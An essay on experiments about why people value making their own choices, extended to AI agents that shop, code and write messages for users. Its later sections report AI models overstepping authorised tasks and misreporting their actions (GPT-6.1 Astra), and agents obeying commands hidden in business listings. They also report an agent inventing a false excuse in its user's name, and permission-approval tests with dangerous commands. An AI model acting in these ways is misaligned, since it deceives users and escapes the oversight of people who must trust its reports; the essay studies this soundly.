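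Distrust of the stranger doesn't seem to explain the result either. If both lotteries are equally good, even a careless or malicious stranger can't do harm by picking one. People who said they trusted others would also pay about as much to choose as people who said they didn't. The choice involved no puzzle that people might enjoy solving, and no skill that they might overrate in themselves.

Superstition is harder to rule out. Lübbecke and Schnedler describe a 2017 experiment by Randolph Sloof and Ferdinand von Siemens, in which people paid to decide which of two identical lotteries to play. Sloof and von Siemens argued that these people thought their own pick would be luckier. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, participants had found the two lotteries equally good when they picked for themselves. But some may have felt that either lottery would be less lucky if a stranger picked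 it, and so have paid for a better chance that didn't exist.

The design also leaves out a case that matters for AI agents, in which a person prefers one option, such as a woman who wants to go to Lisbon rather than Oslo and whose agent books Lisbon. Freundt and colleagues allow that the value of choosing may depend on what one chooses. People with a strong preference might care more about choosing for themselves, because the choice expresses something about them, or less, because whoever decides for them has an obvious answer to follow.

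*Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* reports that people who had a choice about their work performed better, and not only because they could choose work that suited them. If that holds generally, an employee would perform worse on a task her manager assigned than on the same task if she had picked it herself, even if he correctly guessed which one she would pick.

### Another person, a coin or an AI

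People who pay to choose may like choosing, or they may dislike having somebody else choose for them. Freundt and colleagues note that they can't separate these motives with their main experiment, because it measures only the difference between choosing and having somebody else choose. In 2023 they ran a version in which a coin toss made the choice instead of a stranger.

| | Stranger, online | Stranger, laboratory | Coin, online |
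|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Average payment to choose | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

With the coin, the average price fell by half. Among the people who had chosen most consistently, it fell further, from 76 points to 15, which isn't significantly different from zero. The coin version had only 97 such people, and if their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the true average could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 50 points. Still, people seem to be paying in good part to keep another person from deciding.

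This would make sense to Pettit, because the republican tradition objects to living at the mercy of another person's will, and a coin has no will. But *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan, the desire for independence from other people, for power and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued keeping control, but only self-reliance was a significant motive. Someone who wants to rely on herself has as much reason to refuse to leave a choice to a coin as to a stranger.

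The tasks differed, so both results could be right. People may want to rely on themselves when a decision takes effort or skill, and may mind a stranger's involvement more when it takes neither. The coin result may also reflect feelings about randomness, since some people dislike leaving things to chance when they could settle them, and others like it. Freundt and colleagues can't tell how much of the payment comes from these feelings and how much from a wish for autonomy. But the stranger and the coin are both unpredictable to the participant, so a dislike of chance alone wouldn't obviously explain why the stranger bothers people more.

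None of these experiments used an AI as the decider, and the two motives suggest different reactions to one. If people mainly dislike being subject to another person, they may mind an AI agent less than a human assistant, at least until they think about the company behind it. If they want to rely on themselves, the agent is no better than the assistant. Freundt and colleagues add that some people might object to a machine even more than to a person.

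Researchers could test this by adapting the German puzzle experiment. People would first privately choose a film for the evening, and then an agent that knew their past choices would choose one for them. When both picked the same film, the researchers would tell some people that it was their own choice and others that it was the agent's. They could then ask people how satisfied they were and whether the choice felt like theirs, and let them decide whether to use the agent again. The last measure matters because people may rate an evening highly and still want to choose the next film themselves.

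Shi and colleagues' experiments on emotional support measured the effect of getting the kind of partner people chose. A film experiment would measure any effect that remained when everyone got what they chose.

Even a small amount of control may matter a lot to people. Lübbecke and Schnedler cite a 2016 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did unless they could adjust the predictions a little. If users of AI agents are similar, letting a woman move her flight by an hour might make her much happier with a trip that the agent planned, even though it would give her very little control over the trip.

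### What people say they want

It would be much easier to ask people whether they want to make their own decisions. Psychologists have questionnaires for this, and Freundt and colleagues gave several to their participants in 2021. One measures how much people want to be in control. Others measure how much people think they determine what happens to them and how capable they feel. A World Values Survey question measures how much freedom and control people feel they have over their lives.

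None of the answers predicted how much people would pay to choose. The strongest link was 0.06, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), and it could have been due to chance. This isn't very surprising for most of the questionnaires, because how much control people say they have may not reflect how much they want. A prisoner may report having no control but want it badly, and a rich man may have so much that he doesn't care about a little more. The result is harder to explain for the questionnaire about wanting control, because that is close to what the experiment measures. Perhaps people who say they like to be in charge are thinking of their jobs and families, and have no strong feelings about lotteries worth a pound or two.

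Surveys also mix together the kinds of value that the experiments try to separate. Someone who tells a pollster that she wants more control over AI may be worried about her privacy or about expensive mistakes. Her answer doesn't show whether she would still want control if she believed the system would always do what she wanted.

Surveys of patients raise the same difficulty. In 2000 Christina Puchalski and colleagues published a survey that asked elderly and seriously ill patients in American hospitals what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. More than two thirds preferred that their family and doctor make the decision rather than follow the wishes the patients had already stated. These patients seem to have cared more about who chose their treatment than about getting the treatment they would have chosen.

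They may have had a practical reason, however. A man can't know in advance exactly how ill he will be, but his wife and doctor will know when the time comes. If he expects them to use that knowledge as he would, leaving them room to decide lets them follow his real wishes more closely. Relatives predict patients' wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time, but he may not know that, or may think his own family would do better. He may also want to spare his wife from carrying out an instruction she finds unbearable. Brenna Kelly, Annette Rid and David Wendler reviewed research on the subject in 2012 and found that people wanted to involve their families, to get treatment that fitted their own wishes, and to avoid burdening their relatives.

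A patient may want his own wishes followed and also want his family to decide for him, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a predictor indicates that a patient would probably refuse a ventilator, but his wife wants the doctors to use one. If he wanted his own wishes followed above all, the doctors should give the prediction a lot of weight. If he wanted his wife to decide even when she was wrong about his wishes, following an accurate prediction would go against what he wanted. Wendler and colleagues surveyed hospital patients in 2016, and most favoured using predictors to help make decisions. That supports giving the wife better information, but it doesn't settle what should happen when she rejects it.

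The experiments and the patient surveys therefore measure different things. Participants in the lottery experiment could choose for themselves, and the researchers took great care to make the outcome equally good if they didn't. An unconscious patient can't choose at the time, and the outcome depends heavily on who does. Someone can be happy to leave resuscitation to her husband and still be annoyed when he orders her lunch, so the surveys don't show that most people are content to have others decide for them, nor do the experiments show that most patients would object to it.

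### What a price can show about freedom

A participant who likes both lotteries equally has no preference for the stranger to go against. Yet many people would still pay to keep the stranger from choosing for them, so they value control for some reason other than making sure they get what they prefer. This is evidence against the view that people want control only as a means to good outcomes. Sen doesn't hold that view, since he counts control as one element of freedom.

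A different result would not have refuted Sen or his critics. If nobody had been willing to pay anything to choose, Sugden could still say that liberty concerns choice, and that these people simply didn't care about liberty in lotteries. A man who has never wanted to leave his country loses a freedom when the government closes the border, even if he wouldn't pay to have it reopened. If everyone had been willing to give up half their winnings, Sen could say that they valued the process of choosing very highly, which would not contradict his judgement about the unconscious patient. People might also pay to choose for reasons that have little to do with freedom, such as the pride of solving a puzzle unaided.

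The people who would pay to avoid choosing are also a reason not to define a person's freedom as whatever they would pay for. On that definition, a stranger who picked their lottery for them would make them freer, but would make people who would pay to choose less free by doing the same thing. It seems more natural to say that the people who avoid choosing have given up some control because they would rather not have it, since someone can understand what freedom is and still find it a nuisance.

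Everyone in the lottery experiment, however, decided whether to let the stranger choose, so even those who handed over the choice used their freedom as control to do so. The holiday agent that books a trip before its user has thought about it doesn't give her that decision. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only people who had been asked whether they wanted to choose. Some of those people might have been happier if someone had picked a lottery for them without asking, while others might have been furious. The prices people name when offered the choice can't show how they would feel if nobody had offered it.

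What people will pay to choose also depends on what they are used to. Freundt and colleagues suggest that one more choice may be worth less to somebody who already makes many. By that reasoning, a woman whose agents decide almost everything for her should be willing to pay more than most people to decide something herself. But she might equally have lost interest in deciding, as the prisoner in Berlin's example loses interest in leaving his cell. She would then offer a low price because she has little control, so the price wouldn't be good evidence that she doesn't need any.

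The experiments do bear on a more limited part of Sen's view. He holds that how a result comes about can be part of what a person wants, so anyone who decides for her according to her preferences has to know whether she would rather choose for herself. People clearly differ on this. If the lottery figures carried over to everyday purchases, an agent that always decided without asking would go against the wishes of about 54 people in every 100, and one that always insisted on asking would go against those of 27. The questionnaires suggest that an agent couldn't find out which users want to choose by asking them whether they like to be in control. It might do better to offer them the choice now and then and see who takes it.

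## Observations of AI agents acting for people

AI agents now act for many people outside laboratories. According to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, passed 10 million active users in November 2026. Companies that run agents can record what users request, approve and interrupt, and some have published their findings.

The choices an agent makes for a person can come from four sources. Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 3 May. The city and date are her instructions. The agent picks an aisle seat because it has stored her remark that she likes them, and a morning flight because she has usually flown in the morning. It adds a checked bag because its maker set that as the default. She has asked for the city, the date and the seat, though she may have changed her mind about the seat since. The flight time rests on a prediction of what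 she would choose. The bag does too if the maker chose the default because most travellers want one, but not if the maker chose it to earn a commission.

### What people hand over

Most of the published data concern shopping and software. Forter, a company that screens online orders for shops, counts only orders that an agent completes, from finding the product to paying. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that over the Black Friday weekend agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network as in the previous year's peak season, when they had placed almost none. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cites $20 million in agents' orders that weekend through the digital wallet of Stripe, a payments company. A year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping weekend, 2,000 times as much. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları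 satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports data from another company, Accertify, in which agents made well under 1% of purchases.

People are much more willing to use AI to look for things than to let it pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. In a survey described in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, while 67% said they would be unlikely to. These answers don't show how many people want to choose for themselves, because some may simply not trust an agent with their money. In Accertify's survey, 73% of consumers wouldn't give an agent their card details. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which helps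 people who fear an expensive mistake but doesn't help those who want to choose what they buy.

Forter also found that agent orders averaged $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. People may use agents for more expensive purchases, or the people who use agents may be richer. The agents may also buy more expensive things than their users would have bought. Only this last explanation would count against the agents, and we can't tell from order values whether it is true.

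A shop can also limit what an agent can get for its user. Amazon blocked Muse from its site, so a woman who wants something only Amazon sells can't get it through Muse, even if Muse predicts her wishes correctly and Meta wants it to buy the item.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent, though the agents also sent meeting reminders and booked restaurants. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions involving a person is probably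 lower than 73%.

### Approving, interrupting and clicking through

Anthropic could follow users more closely in Claude Code, its own agent for writing software. When it did this study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

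Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This looks like Pettit's virtual control, as when a householder leaves her gardener alone until the garden displeases her. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something that time, and we can't tell from the study how many problems users missed. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrusted the agent gave up long before their 750th session.

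In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In 5%, the user had changed what the task required, and in 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of this last group may have valued doing the step themselves, as the students who paid to keep their own answers did, while others may have trusted themselves more than the agent.

Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to let the user choose between several approaches. When an agent can't tell what its user would want, stopping to let her choose gives her freedom as control over that decision. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and a user can't correct a wrong guess that the agent never tells her about.

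A recorded approval may not reflect a considered choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have been worse. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

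An approval rate of 97% is therefore a poor measure of how often the agent did what people wanted. If users rejected only unwanted actions, the same log could mean that 3 in every 100 actions were unwanted and users caught them all, or that about 22 were unwanted and users caught only 13.6% of them. Real users are probably more careful than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk, so the figure of 22 may be much too high.

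In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. A second program now checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so users are probably safer. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, though, because it sells the agent, and an agent that stops less often is more useful. The program mainly checks for danger, so if Claude picks a harmless design that the user would have disliked, the action goes through. A developer who turned on automated review has decided to leave such choices to Claude, but someone who never changed the setting may not have made that decision, even if she saw the notice about the new default.

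To review an agent's work, a person also needs it to stay within its limits and report accurately what it did. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did neither reliably enough in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes gave a false account of its actions. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes British government tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations sometimes noted that an action was out of scope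 and took it anyway. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards, and the model may have recognised the simulation. Such tests show that an agent can represent a person's wishes correctly and still not follow them, but they don't show how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use.

### Agents that shop and bargain

Researchers can tell whether an agent gets people what they want only if they know what those people want. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) therefore used invented customers with specified wants. Its simulated market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as a restaurant with live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, a customer who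 wanted an $11 plate of flautas with live music would gain $13 if her agent bought it for $9, but would lose $9 if the restaurant had no music.

The best agents came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse again when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This does no harm if later offers are no better. But if a restaurant that replied later would have served the same meal for less, the customer pays more because another restaurant replied faster, which has nothing to do with her preferences.

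Some businesses hid commands to the agents in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their customers' money to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed the commands. Newer models may do better on all these measures. The customers were invented, so the experiment couldn't show whether real ones would have noticed anything wrong.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then made offers and closed deals with one another without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in their belongings and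 exchanged them.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. When the two models sold the same item in different versions, Opus got $3.64 more on average, which is a lot when the median price was $12. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

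The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some people may have noticed the difference and not cared about a few dollars. But virtual control depends on people noticing when an arrangement stops suiting them, and someone with only one agent wouldn't have a second set of results to compare, as these 28 people did.

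The agents could adopt the bargaining style people asked for more easily than they could get the results people wanted from it. An employee named Rowan asked his agent to bargain like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so at length. Other people told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not significantly affect how much they sold or what prices they got.

Claude, acting as one man's agent, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but admitted that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. Claude was right about which snowboard he would choose if he had none, but, as with the unconscious patient who cannot swallow, it needed to know what he would prefer in his actual situation.

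Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% would pay for such an agent. This is encouraging, but the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agent. Nobody bargained for themselves in any of the four versions, so the experiment shows that people were content with the deals but not whether they would have made the same ones.

### Messages that users later disowned

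An agent in Project Deal arranged for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. While doing so, it apologised for a slow reply, saying that a move to a new home had kept life busy. It had made up the move. The user got the day with the dog, but the agent had told the colleague a false story in the user's name.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens when people let an AI write their personal messages or settle their moral questions. They used Claude to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. Delegating an action isn't disempowering in itself. A woman who asks an AI to write a public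 comment on a plan to clear a forest isn't disempowered under this definition as long as the comment reflects her position. This is close to Sen's view, except that the definition covers only a person's deeper values, so an AI that bought someone the wrong brand of coffee wouldn't be disempowering them.

Researchers can seldom tell a user's deeper values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations in which the user was at risk. The three main risks were that users would form false beliefs, hand over value judgements, or hand over decisions and actions that involve their values. Each was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A user who relied on the AI for moral judgement in general counted as a severe case. Milder cases were more common. The researchers closely examined conversations with a moderate or severe risk, including 7,883 in which users handed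 over value judgements and 13,172 in which they handed over decisions or actions. If those were all such cases in the sample, they made up about one conversation in 190 and one in 114, respectively. The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

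In some of these conversations, the AI wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying. Users asked what to say, seemed to send the text unchanged, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the AI.

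These users had a good deal of freedom as control, since they asked for the words, could read them first, and pressed send. But some of them sent messages that didn't express what they wanted to say, so their case is nearly the reverse of that of Sen's patient, who controls nothing but gets the treatment he would have chosen. Their regret doesn't prove that the messages failed to express what they wanted, because people also regret messages they write themselves, especially when the reply is unkind, and someone who has just been rejected may find it comforting to blame the AI.

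In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of approving ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. So a company that trained an agent to win immediate approval could reward it for taking over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may simply want to defer, which is not a mistake under their definition.

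### What users would have chosen unaided

Sen's claim depends on what a person would have chosen, and none of these records contain that. A purchase log shows the hotel a woman accepted but not the one she would have found for herself. Most of the figures also come from companies that sell agents or handle their payments. Anthropic published some findings that reflect badly on its products, such as the messages users regretted, but outsiders can't check the conversations or find out what other companies chose not to publish.

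A provider could learn much more by occasionally withholding the agent's suggestion. Suppose an agent proposes a hotel to each of 100 users, and 90 accept. The provider picks another 100 similar users at random, records which hotel the agent would have proposed to each, and lets them choose for themselves. If only 30 pick the hotel the agent would have proposed, then about 60 of the 90 people who accepted would have chosen a different hotel. Some of them may be glad the agent found a better hotel than they would have. Others may have accepted because they were tired and the hotel was good enough. The provider could tell these groups apart by showing people both hotels after the trip and asking which they would rather have had.

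This test would be most useful for agents that act on predictions without asking, but there is almost no published evidence about them. The Claude Code users gave the agent tasks, the employees in Project Deal gave interviews, and the people who regretted their messages had asked for those messages. The provider would also need to run the test on new users. A woman whose agent has booked her hotels for five years may have come to like the kind it books, so her unaided choice would match the agent's partly because the agent had shaped her taste.
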